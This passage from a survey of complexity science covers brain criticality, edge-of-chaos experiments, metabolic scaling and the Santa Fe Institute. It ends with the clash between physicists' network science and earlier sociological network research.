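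Other groups soon reported avalanches in living animals. *Repertoires of Spike Avalanches Are Modulated by Behavior and Novelty* (2016) lists reports in cats, monkeys, mice and humans, recorded with methods from single electrodes to brain scanners. In *Irregular spiking of pyramidal neurons organizes as scale-invariant neuronal avalanches* (2015), Bellay, Klaus and colleagues watched individual neurons as rats woke from anaesthesia. Single neurons began to fire more irregularly, while the group began to produce avalanches without a typical size. This result makes it harder to dismiss avalanches as a side effect of anaesthesia or damaged tissue.

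Researchers also ran stricter tests. In a critical system, long and short avalanches should have the same average shape when scaled to the same length and height. Miller, Yu and Plenz (2019), in *The scale-invariant, temporal profile of neuronal avalanches in relation to cortical γ–oscillations*, found this in awake monkeys. The shape was an upside-down parabola, and the scaling exponent was close to 2, so an avalanche that lasted twice as long involved about four times as much activity. Few of the simple mechanisms above would produce this pattern by chance.

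Even so, Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2017 that networks away from any critical point can produce both power laws and matching shapes. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann pointed out in 2018 that electrodes pick up only a tiny fraction of the neurons, which biases estimates of how activity spreads. After correcting for this, they found that each spike in rats, cats and monkeys caused about 0.98 further spikes on average. One extra spike therefore leads to about 50 in all, by the same arithmetic as for firms whose price rises set off others. A brain at 0.98 is close to critical, and it might stay slightly below the critical point to avoid the runaway activity of an epileptic seizure.

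Models also differ on which two states a critical brain would lie between. Most assumed a boundary between silence and lasting activity, but *Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations* (2019) argued that a boundary at which neurons begin to oscillate together fits the recordings better.

The hypothesis is more popular than ever. In a 2025 paper in *Neuron*, Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew analysed two decades of published recordings and concluded that healthy brains tune themselves to criticality. In *Self-organized and self-sustained ensemble activity patterns* (2025), Doherty, Jung and Lytton briefly stimulated about 181 of the more than 10,000 neurons in a detailed simulation of a mouse's motor cortex, then looked for avalanches in the resulting activity. A simulation can show that realistic circuits can produce avalanches, but not that living circuits rely on them.

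The claim that the brain operates at or near a critical point is the best supported of Bak's large claims. Neuroscientists test it with their own instruments and in their own journals, and the tests have become stricter over time. They now disagree mostly about whether the brain is exactly critical or only close to it, which boundary it is close to, and whether this improves how it works. There is much less evidence for self-organized criticality in economies.

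### Computation at the edge of chaos

While Bak was developing the sandpile model, other complexity researchers similarly proposed that systems compute best at the boundary between order and chaos, and that evolution drives them there.

Researchers studied the edge of chaos with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every time step, all cells update at once according to a fixed table, which lists a cell's new value for each possible combination of its own value and its neighbours' values. If the table includes only one neighbour on each side, there are eight combinations. Under the majority rule, for example, 110 gives 1 and 100 gives 0.

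Christopher Langton summarised each table with one number, $\lambda$. For automata with two values, it is the share of entries that give 1, so the majority rule has $\lambda = 4/8 = 0.5$. When $\lambda$ is near 0, almost everything turns to 0 and the row freezes. As $\lambda$ rises towards one half, typical rules produce repeating patterns, then long-lasting complicated patterns, and finally apparent randomness. Langton argued that computation needs both memory and communication. A frozen row can store information but not send it, and a chaotic one scrambles it, so the best place to look for computation would be the critical value of $\lambda$ in between.

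In 1988 Norman Packard reported an experiment that seemed to confirm this. He used a genetic algorithm, the same kind of simulated evolution as in the Santa Fe stock market, to breed rules for a specific task. If a row starts with more 1s than 0s, every cell should end up as 1, and otherwise every cell should end up as 0. This is hard because each cell sees only itself and three neighbours on each side, while the answer depends on the whole row. Packard started with rules spread evenly over all values of $\lambda$. After 100 generations they had gathered around 0.24 and 0.83, close to his estimates of the two critical values. (There are two because exchanging 0s and 1s turns a low $\lambda$ into a high one.)

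Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), a paper from the Santa Fe Institute itself. They ran the algorithm 30 times, with 100 rules in each run, and tested every rule on 300 starting rows of 149 cells. The final rules gathered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none were near the critical values.

They also explained why this was to be expected. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, since swapping them in the starting row swaps the correct answer. Suppose a rule has $\lambda = 0.25$, so three quarters of its entries give 0. On some rows with slightly more 1s than 0s, it will remove 1s until they are in the minority, and the row will then wrongly end up as all 0s. A rule that does the task well should therefore have $\lambda$ near one half. The best rule they knew of, which three mathematicians had designed by hand for another purpose, has $\lambda$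 of exactly one half. It scored about 98 per cent, against 95 for the best evolved rule. This rule isn't chaotic, although one half is in the middle of the range that Packard had measured as chaotic. That is possible because $\lambda$ describes only the average behaviour of many rules.

The rules moved towards one half partly because, whatever the task, most possible tables have roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. With seven cells in view, the table has $2^7 = 128$ entries, and there are about 16 million times as many tables with 64 ones as with 32. When Mitchell and colleagues picked survivors at random, regardless of performance, the rules still drifted to one half. Selection for performance then pushed them slightly away from it. The evolved rules used a shortcut, such as turning everything to 0 unless the row contained a large block of 1s, which works more reliably with a $\lambda$ a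 little below one half.

Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings for their repeat of his experiment, and they never found out why the results differed. They tried adding a mechanism that Packard had used to keep the rules diverse, but it made little difference. They showed that this task could not test the general idea that evolution moves rules toward the edge of chaos, because the task's symmetry fixes the best $\lambda$ in advance, wherever the edge is. This did not refute the idea, but Packard's result had been its main experimental support, and without it the idea rested on little more than an appealing intuition.

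### Narrower versions

Biologists are still testing a related idea about genes. In the late 1960s Stuart Kauffman modelled genes as switches, each following a random rule with $K$ other genes as inputs. Each gene is an input to $K$ others on average, and each of those responds to a change with probability one half. A change therefore spreads to an average of $K/2$ genes at the next step, so it dies out when $K$ is below 2 and grows when $K$ is above 2. Kauffman suggested that evolution keeps real cells near this boundary.

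Researchers can now check this in models based on experiments with real cells. In 2018 Bryan Daniels and colleagues found that, across 67 such models, changing one gene typically affected about one other at the next step, as Kauffman would have predicted. But in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos* (2023), Kyu Hyong Park and colleagues followed changes for longer in 72 models and found that most eventually died out. Both results can be right, because a network that looks critical after one step can still turn out to be stable over many.

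The version that works best concerns artificial neural networks, which pass signals through many layers of simple units. Before training, the connections have random strengths. Ben Poole and colleagues showed in 2016 that, in a very wide network, a small difference between two inputs changes in each layer by a factor

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, E\left[\phi'(h)^2\right]$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the suitably scaled variance of the connection strengths, $h$ is the input to a unit, and $\phi'$ is how strongly the unit responds to a small change in that input. The difference is measured by its square. If $\chi$ is 0.9, the difference shrinks to about 0.003 per cent of its original size after 100 layers, and the inputs become almost indistinguishable. If $\chi$ is 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold, as long as it stays small enough for the formula to apply. The corrections that train the network shrink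 or grow by the same factor as they pass back through the layers. Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed that very deep networks of this kind can be trained only when $\chi$ is close to 1. In 2018 another team used the principle to train a network with 10,000 layers.

For the most common type of unit, which passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, about half the units respond, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$ and the boundary lies at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. Kaiming He and colleagues had already recommended this value in 2015, simply to keep signals from fading or exploding, and it became a standard setting, though engineers also have other ways to keep signals stable. Unlike Langton's $\lambda$, $\chi$ directly measures whether information survives as it passes through the network, and the prediction is specifically about whether the network can be trained. The network doesn't reach the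 boundary by self-organization, because the engineer chooses $\sigma_w^2$ before training starts.

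## The search for a general science of complexity

Some supporters of self-organized criticality and the edge of chaos saw these ideas as early pieces of a general theory of systems with many interacting parts. Scientists had wanted such a theory since at least the 1940s.

In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948) used billiards to explain the problem. Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict the path of one ball and, with effort, the paths of two or three. Ten or fifteen balls are too many to follow. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem becomes easier because statistical mechanics can predict averages, such as how many balls hit a given stretch of rail per second. This works only if the balls move haphazardly. If someone lines them up and sends them off in parallel, they never collide, and the predicted averages are wrong.

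Weaver called the haphazard case disorganized complexity. He thought many important questions in biology and the social sciences, such as what a gene is or what the price of wheat depends on, involved organized complexity, in which many parts affect one another in ways that averages miss. He wanted science to learn to handle these problems within 50 years, with the help of computers and "mixed teams" like the wartime groups that had planned Atlantic convoys. However, the main thing these problems had in common was that the old methods failed on them, which did not mean that one new method would work on them all.

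Around 1948, two movements looked for a general science of complexity. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) treated thermostats and the nervous system as cases of feedback, in which a system corrects itself by measuring its own errors. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy promoted a general systems theory, partly because the same equations for growth turned up in unrelated subjects. Feedback became a standard idea in engineering and physiology, but neither movement produced a common science. Work on organized complexity went on separately in biology, economics, sociology and mathematics, which is why *Disconnected, fragmented, or united* (Hidalgo, 2015) calls the subject "born fragmented".

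### What the Santa Fe founders wanted

George Cowan, who led the Santa Fe founders, had first tried to connect physics with human affairs in 1956. According to German, Cowan gave a talk in Aspen on entropy and society, but the audience, who knew Plato better than Boltzmann, did not like it. From 1982 he met weekly with senior colleagues at Los Alamos to plan an institute. According to Li Vigni's sociological study *Complexity sciences*, they agreed on using computers to cross disciplines but not on what to study. Some wanted artificial intelligence, others cognition or living things. The physicist Stephen Wolfram recalls in *My Part in an Origin Story* that he was not hopeful, because the project seemed too closely tied to "the retirement plans of a group of older physicists".

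The physicist Murray Gell-Mann opened both founding workshops in autumn 1984. In *The Concept of the Institute*, he described "a striking phenomenon of convergence in science and scholarship" and gave the example of particle physics and the study of the early universe, which had almost merged. Particular subfields can merge in this way without any general theory. Anderson (1992), in *Complexity II*, gives a similar reason for founding the institute: new sciences such as molecular biology and radio astronomy had grown up outside the university departments for established subjects.

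The stated aims soon became more ambitious. The Santa Fe Institute's *1992 Annual Report on Scientific Programs* (1992) said the institute was "founded on the premise that there are common principles" behind complex adaptive systems (CAS), meaning systems that learn or evolve, such as economies, immune systems and ecosystems. In a lecture, John Holland spoke of "general principles that govern all CAS behavior" and hoped they would help with trade balances, AIDS and mental illness.

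Funding came slowly. The MacArthur and Carnegie foundations provided $50,000 for the founding workshops, and the Department of Energy later provided $250,000 a year for four years. Erich Bloch, the head of the National Science Foundation, was noncommittal until a former governor of New Mexico asked him over dinner how experts who judge proposals from their own fields could support anything new. Bloch then matched the Department of Energy's grant. Reed's support for the economics programme came to $1 million over four years. By 1992, according to Anderson, the annual budget had reached $2–3 million.

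### Tools, mechanisms and laws

"Common principles" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest meaning of a general science of complexity is that the same tools are useful in different fields. A researcher can show this by taking a method from one field and using it to solve a problem in another better than existing methods do. Random matrix theory met this standard when physicists who had used it to study atomic nuclei applied it to stock correlations. But we learn little about two systems from the fact that the same tool works on both, since statisticians fit straight lines to both crop yields and exam results.

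A stronger claim is that the same mechanism operates in different systems. To show this, researchers have to observe the process in each system, or interfere with it and see the predicted change, because many different processes can produce similar outcomes, such as a power law. Holland's 1994 lectures, which the Santa Fe Institute (1994) summarised in its bulletin, contain a good candidate. A checkers player who makes a triple jump has to work out which much earlier move deserves the credit, and Holland thought that complex adaptive systems in general face this problem. Some computer programs solve it by passing credit back step by step, from each prediction to the one before. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much as this method requires, responding at first to an unexpected reward and, after training, to the signal that predicts it. This is good evidence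 that brains share a mechanism with some programs, but economies and ecosystems would each need separate evidence.

The most ambitious claim is that different systems obey common laws, meaning quantitative relations that hold whatever the systems' details, like the critical exponents that water and magnets share. Anyone who proposes such a law has to derive a number, specify where it should hold, and then find it in systems not used in the derivation. The institute did not distinguish between these meanings in its early statements, so people could mistake a useful tool for progress towards a law.

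### Horgan's critique

In June 1995 the journalist John Horgan (1995), in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, an article for *Scientific American*, accused the institute of promising far more than it had delivered. Much of his evidence came from insiders. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist on its board, complained of "tremendous hype" and of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers notice that a simulation looks like some biological or physical phenomenon and immediately treat it as a model of one. Melanie Mitchell, who had helped to overturn the main experiment on the edge of chaos, did not know what a unified theory would even mean. Anderson warned that a good general principle at one level of nature need not work at every level. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike systems in computers, "basically a fact-free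 science". (Li Vigni wrongly presents "fact-free" as Horgan's own verdict on the whole institute.)

Complexity researchers also could not agree on what complexity was. The physicist Seth Lloyd had collected at least 31 definitions. One of the most precise, from Gregory Chaitin of IBM, measures a text's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" need only a short program, while a million random digits need one about as long as the digits themselves. By this measure, a page of random typing is more complex than a page of *Finnegans Wake*. Gell-Mann and Lloyd later proposed counting only the description of a system's regularities, which gives random typing a low score but requires someone to decide what counts as a regularity.

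The founders knew about this difficulty. George Cowan had written in 1987 that "there is no quantitative, general measure of complexity". Researchers can do without one for many purposes, such as developing tools, just as biologists work without an agreed definition of life, but a law that relates complexity to something else requires a definition of complexity. The institute's 1992 annual report still listed the relationship between complexity and adaptability as an open question, although "complex adaptive systems" were its main subject.

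Arthur told Horgan that 90 per cent of the exaggeration came from journalists. This is hard to accept, since the largest claims appeared in Holland's lecture and the annual report, and Li Vigni found that the institute cultivated favourable press coverage. Bak replied more boldly that the theory could explain "something about everything", and predicted that economics and psychology would become hard sciences in the following years, as particle physics had. More than thirty years later, neither field has done so.

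Horgan also overreached. The philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues had argued that nobody can prove a computer model of a natural system true, and Horgan cited their argument to refute the hope of finding simple rules behind complicated phenomena. But forecasters cannot prove their weather models true, and they still test them every day and improve them.

According to Li Vigni, the article had a huge effect. The institute excluded some people and officially gave up the search for a general theory. Its members turned to narrower theories about subjects such as contagion, ageing and metabolism, which crossed a few fields. The article can't have been the only cause, because the insiders had doubts before Horgan quoted them.

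### A candidate law: metabolism and body mass

Metabolism is the best test of whether these narrower theories could produce a law. In 1997 Geoffrey West, a physicist at Los Alamos, and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published a theory in *Science* of how an animal's energy use depends on its mass. The relation usually takes the form

$$B = B_0 M^{\beta}$$

where $B$ is the metabolic rate at rest, $M$ is body mass and $B_0$ is a constant. Nineteenth-century physiologists expected $\beta$ to be 2/3, because animals lose heat through their surface. An animal twice as long as another of the same shape has eight times the mass but only four times the surface, and $8^{2/3} = 4$.

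In 1932 Max Kleiber, who worked on farm animals in California, fitted data on species from a dove to a steer and got an exponent of 0.74. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026) describes how he later popularised the round figure of 3/4 and saw "not much point in discussing" the difference. The difference matters little for feeding cattle, but the exponent matters a great deal for choosing between theories. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another needs 1,000 times as much energy if $\beta$ is 3/4 and about 460 times as much if it is 2/3.

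West, Brown and Enquist derived 3/4 from the layout of the blood vessels. They assumed that capillaries are the same size in every mammal and that blood volume is proportional to body mass. In the large vessels, they also assumed, the branches have the same total cross-section as the vessel they come from. A simplified version of the argument applies this rule everywhere. Suppose an animal has $N$ capillaries. Its metabolic rate is proportional to $N$, because the capillaries deliver the oxygen, and so is the total cross-section of its vessels. The route from the heart to a capillary gets longer in proportion to $N^{1/3}$, because the network has to fill three dimensions. Blood volume is roughly cross-section times length, so

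$$M \propto N \times N^{1/3} = N^{4/3}, \qquad B \propto N \propto M^{3/4}$$

An animal with 1,000 times as many capillaries has routes ten times as long and therefore 10,000 times as much blood.

This theory has a factual basis. It derives a scaling exponent from anatomy, and related quantities also scale roughly as quarter powers of body mass. A mammal 10,000 times heavier than another has a pulse about a tenth as fast and lives about ten times as long, so both hearts beat about the same number of times in a lifetime. West and Brown (2005), in *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems*, extended the approach to plants, growth and mitochondria.

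But biologists who tested the exponent often got other values. In 2003, Craig White and Roger Seymour found an exponent of about 2/3 across 619 species of mammals, after allowing for differences in body temperature and digestion. Cattle, like Kleiber's steer, digest for so long that their resting metabolic rate is hard to measure. The case for a single exponent is weaker outside mammals. *The Relevance of Time in Biological Scaling* reports exponents from 0 to above 1, with averages for major groups of plants and animals usually between about 2/3 and 1. In bacteria and other prokaryotes, metabolic rate rises faster than mass, as *Exploring the Evolution-Coupling Hypothesis* notes.

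Critics also attacked the derivation. In *Is West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling mathematically correct*, Kozłowski and Konarzewski (2004) argued that its assumptions conflict, because the number of fixed-size capillaries needed to reach the whole body should increase in proportion to body mass. Brown, West and Enquist replied that the critics had misread the model, which implies that each capillary supplies more tissue in a larger animal.

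A more damaging result came from Van Savage, who had helped to defend the theory. *Red herrings and rotten fish* (West, Savage and colleagues, 2002) had put the exponent near 3/4 for both animals and plants. In 2008 Savage and two other colleagues showed that the model gives exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large animals. Narrow vessels, where friction matters more, branch according to a different rule and make up more of the network in small mammals. Over the actual range of sizes, the model predicts an exponent of about 0.81, which fits the data worse. Two years later, Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the data for mammals curve upwards on logarithmic scales, so no single exponent fits them all.

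Three quarters is therefore a useful approximation for comparing mammals of very different sizes, but it is not a universal law. Even an exact law would describe branching supply networks, and there is no obvious reason it should apply to minds or economies. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt, West and colleagues found different exponents for cities. Cities with twice the population had about 2.4 times as many patents but only 1.8 times as much road surface.

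Even so, biologists took the theory seriously and have argued about it in their own journals for decades. Two of its three authors were ecologists, and it addressed an existing puzzle in biology, as Gabaix's work did in economics.

### An institute without departments

The Santa Fe Institute could survive without a general theory because it had never organised itself as a discipline. Its founders had planned to award doctorates but gave this up in the 1990s, when it was clear they would never get the large endowment they had hoped for. In 1995 Horgan counted six full-time researchers in Santa Fe and 50 external faculty. About half of that year's $5 million budget came from the federal government and the rest from private donors.

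Most researchers at the institute were visitors. In 1992 more than 100 of them spent a total of 212 months there, or about 18 people working for a year. Nearly 60 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows attended that year's summer school. The institute also published its workshop proceedings as a book series, and it now has its own press. According to Pines in *An Institution without Fiefdoms*, the physicist John Hopfield had suggested the series as a way to gain scientific credibility. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's economic and geographical influence*, explains that tight budgets and opposition from neighbours kept the institute from building laboratories, which reinforced its preference for computer models.

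Other countries copied parts of this arrangement. More than sixty complexity institutes existed by 2010, and the European Commission spent over €100 million on the field between 2004 and 2015. But few universities offer doctorates in complexity science, and young researchers who leave an institute have to persuade an ordinary department to hire them. When Li Vigni interviewed 115 complexity scientists, only six still wanted to make the field a discipline. A German biophysicist recalled colleagues who refused to put "complexity" in a project's title because the word was "too oversold".

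Physicists have been more welcoming. Giorgio Parisi received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, which honoured work on complex physical systems. He had solved a standard model of spin glasses around 1979, before the institute existed, and researchers later applied the same mathematics to neural networks and the minority game. This is much stronger evidence that common tools are useful than that common laws exist.

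In recent years the Santa Fe Institute has described its aim as understanding the patterns that physical, biological and social systems share, which is a looser goal than finding general principles. William Tracy, a vice president of the institute, writes that economic ideas once considered "beyond heterodox", including agents with limited rationality, are increasingly mainstream. Tracy is right about limited rationality, but psychologists did more than complexity researchers to persuade economists to accept it.

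## Physicists' network science and the sociologists who came first

In the late 1990s physicists began to look for laws common to networks of people, web pages, power stations and proteins. Sociologists had been mapping social networks since the 1930s and had worked out much of the mathematics. The physicists repeated some of the sociologists' results, as econophysicists had repeated economists' results, but this migration produced a large new field whose tools biologists and epidemiologists now use.

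### Social networks before 1998

Fourteen girls ran away from the Hudson School for Girls in upstate New York within two weeks in autumn 1932, about 30 times the usual rate. The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno and his collaborator Helen Jennings had mapped which girls liked one another. According to *Network Analysis in the Social Sciences* (Borgatti, Mehra and colleagues, 2009), Moreno argued that whether and when a girl ran away depended more on her position in this network than on her personality. He hoped to create a kind of physics, with "social atoms" and laws of "social gravitation".

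From the late 1940s, Alex Bavelas and his students at MIT gave small groups problems to solve and controlled who could communicate with whom. Groups arranged as a star, with everyone connected only to one central person, did better than groups arranged in a circle. This was surprising because a circle could in theory be faster. But its best time required trading messages in a complicated order, and in practice people passed what they knew to whoever was most central and waited for the answer.

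Centrality is a number that measures how important a node's position in a network is. In *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street*, the sociologist Linton Freeman describes four measures that had become standard by about 1980. To see how they differ, suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are friends with one another, Cara is also friends with Dan, and Dan is friends with Eve.

Degree is a person's number of friends. Closeness depends on the total number of steps to everyone else, and a lower total means a more central position. Betweenness, which Freeman defined in 1977, measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two other people:

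$$b_i = \sum_{j<k} \frac{g_{jk}(i)}{g_{jk}}$$

Here $g_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths between $j$ and $k$, and $g_{jk}(i)$ is how many of them pass through $i$. The paths from Ann to Dan, Ann to Eve, Ben to Dan and Ben to Eve all go through Cara, so her betweenness is 4. Dan's is 3, because Ann, Ben and Cara can reach Eve only through him.

The fourth measure gives more credit for friends who are themselves important. In 1953 Leo Katz counted a person's friends, their friends, and so on, with less weight at each step. Phillip Bonacich later showed how to capture the same idea with one rule, that each person's score $x$ is proportional to the sum of their friends' scores:

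$$\lambda x_i = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{friends of } i} x_j$$

In this network $\lambda$ is 2.21, and the four measures are:

| Person | Degree | Total steps to others | Betweenness | Bonacich score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Cara | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Dan | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Eve | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.26 |

Ann and Dan have the same number of friends, but Ann's friends are better connected and Dan has more control over what other people hear. Social scientists used such differences to explain particular events. For example, John Padgett and Christopher Ansell attributed the rise of the Medici in fifteenth-century Florence partly to the family's high betweenness in the city's network of marriages and business deals.

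Social network researchers took a long time to organise. In a review of Freeman's history of the field, the sociologist Charles Kadushin recalls that groups at different universities worked on networks for decades without using the word or building on one another's results. They got an international association in 1977, the journal *Social Networks* in 1978 and an annual conference in 1981. By the time the physicists arrived, the field was well established and had a literature they could read.

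### Small worlds

The small-world problem is the question of how many acquaintances it takes to connect two strangers. In the 1950s the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and the mathematician Manfred Kochen estimated that chains with at most two intermediaries connect at least half of all pairs of Americans. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested their ideas in 1967, which led to the phrase "six degrees of separation".

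Such short chains would be easy to explain if people chose their friends at random. Someone with 100 friends, each with 100 others, would have 10,000 friends of friends and could reach a million people in one more step. But a person's friends tend to know one another, so each step reaches far fewer new people.

In 1998 Duncan Watts, whom Freeman calls a physicist-engineer, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz published a simple model in *Nature* that has both features:

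1. Arrange 1,000 people in a ring and link each of them to the ten nearest, five on either side.
2. Go through the 5,000 links one by one. With probability $p$, detach one end and attach it to someone chosen at random.
3. Measure the average number of steps between two people, and the clustering, which is how often two friends of the same person are also friends with each other.

If $p$ is 0, two people are 50 steps apart on average, and the clustering is two thirds. If $p$ is 1, the network is random, with an average distance of about three steps and a clustering of about 1 per cent. When $p$ is 0.01, only about 50 links move, but the average distance falls by roughly four fifths, because a shortcut across the ring shortens the paths of everyone near either end of it, as well as the two people it connects. The clustering hardly changes, because three mutual friends remain so if none of their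 three links moves, which has a probability of $0.99^3$, or 97 per cent.

Watts and Strogatz found the same combination of short paths and high clustering among film actors who had worked together, in the power grid of the western United States and in the nervous system of a worm. The evidence from actors is a little weaker than it looks, because counting everyone in the same film as linked guarantees a lot of clustering.

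The small-world problem and the idea of modelling it mathematically both predated Watts and Strogatz. They were the first to show that a few random links are enough to make a network a small world, and to give evidence that this also applies outside society. Freeman agrees that their concepts and tools were "all brand new", but complains that they cited neither Pool and Kochen nor a 1970 model by the sociologist Harrison White.

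### Hubs and the rich-get-richer model

The following year the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published a model of a different feature of networks, hubs with far more links than other nodes. In *Network Science as a Falsifiable Discipline* (December 2025), Barabási recalls that his group built a program to map part of the World Wide Web in 1998. They expected most pages to have a similar number of links, as in a random network. But the numbers approximately followed a power law, which suggested universality and critical points to someone trained in statistical physics.

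The Barabási-Albert model starts with a few nodes. New ones arrive one at a time, and each makes $m$ links to existing nodes, choosing them with probability proportional to the links they already have. This is preferential attachment. After $t$ arrivals there are about $mt$ links with $2mt$ ends, so a node with $k$ links gains new ones at the rate

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = m\,\frac{k}{2mt} = \frac{k}{2t}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = m\sqrt{t/t_0}$$

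for a node that arrived at time $t_0$. If $m$ is 2 and the network has a million nodes, the 100th to arrive has about 200 links and the 10,000th has about 20. A node has more than $k$ links only if it arrived before $t\,m^2/k^2$, so the share of such nodes is $(m/k)^2$. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 2, which network scientists usually quote as 3, the exponent of the density.

Hidalgo traces this mechanism to John Willis and Udny Yule, who used it in the 1920s to explain why a few biological genera contain so many species. In 1955 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, applied it to words. In Simon's model, each word added to a text is new with a fixed probability $a$. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen with probability proportional to how often that word has already appeared. The resulting distribution of word frequencies has a tail exponent of $1/(1-a)$.

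Derek de Solla Price applied the mechanism to a network in 1976. In his model, new scientific papers cite old ones with probability proportional to the citations they already have plus one, since otherwise nobody would ever cite an uncited paper. If we replace the one with any constant $c$, and each paper cites $m$ others, the tail exponent is

$$1 + \frac{c}{m}$$

Price's own version therefore gives $1 + 1/m$. In the Barabási-Albert model, a node's links are the ones it has received plus the $m$ it made when it arrived. This is the same as setting $c = m$, so the formula gives 2, as before. The 1999 model is therefore Price's model with a different constant and undirected links.

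Barabási and Albert's real novelty was in what they did with the mechanism. Price had written about citations, whereas they compared several kinds of network and proposed that growth and preferential attachment explained them all. Physicists also worked out the consequences of having hubs. Suppose that nodes in a network fail at random. If its links are otherwise random, it falls apart when the fraction of failed nodes reaches

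$$f_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle - 1}$$

where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of links and $\langle k^2\rangle$ the average of its square. In a purely random network with an average of four links, $\langle k^2\rangle$ is 20, and the network breaks up when 75 per cent of its nodes have failed. If hubs raise $\langle k^2\rangle$ to 200, it survives until 98 per cent have failed. However, an attacker who removes the hubs first can destroy it quickly. Neither Simon nor Price had derived anything like this.

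Who came first remains contentious. Barabási's 2025 account cites Price's 1965 data on citations and the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", but not Simon's model or Price's.

### The sociologists' complaints

Freeman mapped the citations between articles on small worlds up to 2003. In the five years after Watts and Strogatz's paper, physicists published more on the subject than social network researchers had in 45 years. Few citations crossed between the two groups. Kadushin notes that physicists benefit from their discipline's publishing norms, which partly explains why they published so much, but not why they so rarely cited social network researchers.

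In 2004 Bonacich wrote of an "invasion of the physicists". A year later, Eszter Hargittai complained in a blog post, *Isolated social networkers*, about physicists who had presented an analysis of Eurovision Song Contest voting as new. A sociologist had reported similar findings on the same blog more than a year earlier. Hargittai asked how researchers who wrote about a connected world had missed decades of relevant work.

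She also reprinted two messages from the sociologist John Scott. He objected to a book that presented power laws in networks as a startling discovery, although sociologists had documented them for years. Scott had checked the library catalogue at a leading physicist's university and found that it held both *Social Networks* and the standard textbooks. He thought the main harm was to science rather than to anyone's reputation, because people who rediscover old results have less time to find new ones.

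Before 1998, sociologists had welcomed physicists who learned the existing research on networks. Price and White had both trained in physics, as had Peter Killworth, another well-known network researcher. According to Freeman, all three read the existing literature and contributed to it. White took a second doctorate, in sociology, and his students at Harvard became some of the field's leading figures. This history makes it hard to blame the hostility after 1998 mainly on prejudice against outsiders.

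Barabási admits in his 2025 account that physicists and computer scientists were often ignorant of the traditions of social science, but he argues that the older fields were isolated too. Before 2000, sociologists rarely used the growing mathematics of random graphs, and graph theorists did not mention sociologists' work on small worlds. Physicists connected the two, and by 2007 researchers were citing both together. After network science emerged, he adds, citations of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's classic 1973 paper on the value of casual acquaintances rose sharply from about 100 a year.

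This defence is partly convincing. The physicists did bring the sociologists many new readers, but interest in social networks would have risen anyway with the internet and online social media. Barabási also writes that the Watts-Strogatz paper built on Pool and Kochen's foundations. The paper did address the same problem, but Freeman's complaint was that it did not cite their model.

### How betweenness reached physics

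Mark Newman, the physicist who had modelled extinctions and later helped develop the tests for power laws, did read the sociologists. He found betweenness in a 1994 textbook by Stanley Wasserman and Katherine Faust. In 2001 he used it in *Physical Review E* to study collaboration among scientists, and cited Freeman's 1977 paper. Watts had warned two years earlier that betweenness would probably take too long to compute for large networks, but Newman's paper included a fast method.

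A Korean group of physicists followed with a paper on betweenness the same year and thanked Newman for pointing them to the sociologists' work. In 2002 Petter Holme and three colleagues reviewed degree, closeness and betweenness for physicists, and by 2005 physicists and biologists were also using Bonacich's measure.

Newman and Michelle Girvan also improved on the original idea by applying betweenness to links instead of people, to find groups within a network. In the five-person example, the link between Cara and Dan lies on six shortest paths, more than any other link. Removing it splits the network into a group of three and a pair. On a larger network, one recalculates betweenness after each removal, removes the link that now has the highest value, and repeats. Girvan and Newman tested this method on an anthropologist's data from a karate club that split in two.

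Biologists needed such tools because genome projects had produced large networks that they had few ways to analyse. In 2002 a group of biophysicists treated a folded protein as a network of neighbouring amino acids and found that betweenness could identify the few that were critical to folding. Physicists and biologists soon cited Freeman's 1977 paper far more often than social scientists did. Freeman thought too many of his colleagues saw the physicists as interlopers, and he advised them to build on the physicists' work, as biologists had done.

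### How far the fields have merged

Citation studies give mixed evidence on whether the two groups have merged. Maltseva and Batagelj (2018), in *Social Network Analysis*, studied more than 70,000 publications and found that physicists had become prominent from the 2000s on. One earlier study they review found that physicists had rapidly entered the canon of two leading American sociology journals between 2000 and 2005, which is far more recognition than econophysicists got from economics journals. But another found in 2011 that social network researchers and network scientists still cited different work, and the journal *Social Networks* remained mainly a sociology journal. The two groups now share tools and some famous papers, but they have not become one field.

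Hidalgo, who trained as a physicist, attributes the remaining distance between physicists and sociologists to their different aims. Physicists look for features that many networks share, so they prefer models that ignore who the nodes are. Preferential attachment assumes that people link to hubs but doesn't explain why. People might want status or money, or they might be more likely to hear about a hub. A physicist can ignore the reason if each one produces the same network, but the reason is often what a sociologist most wants to know.

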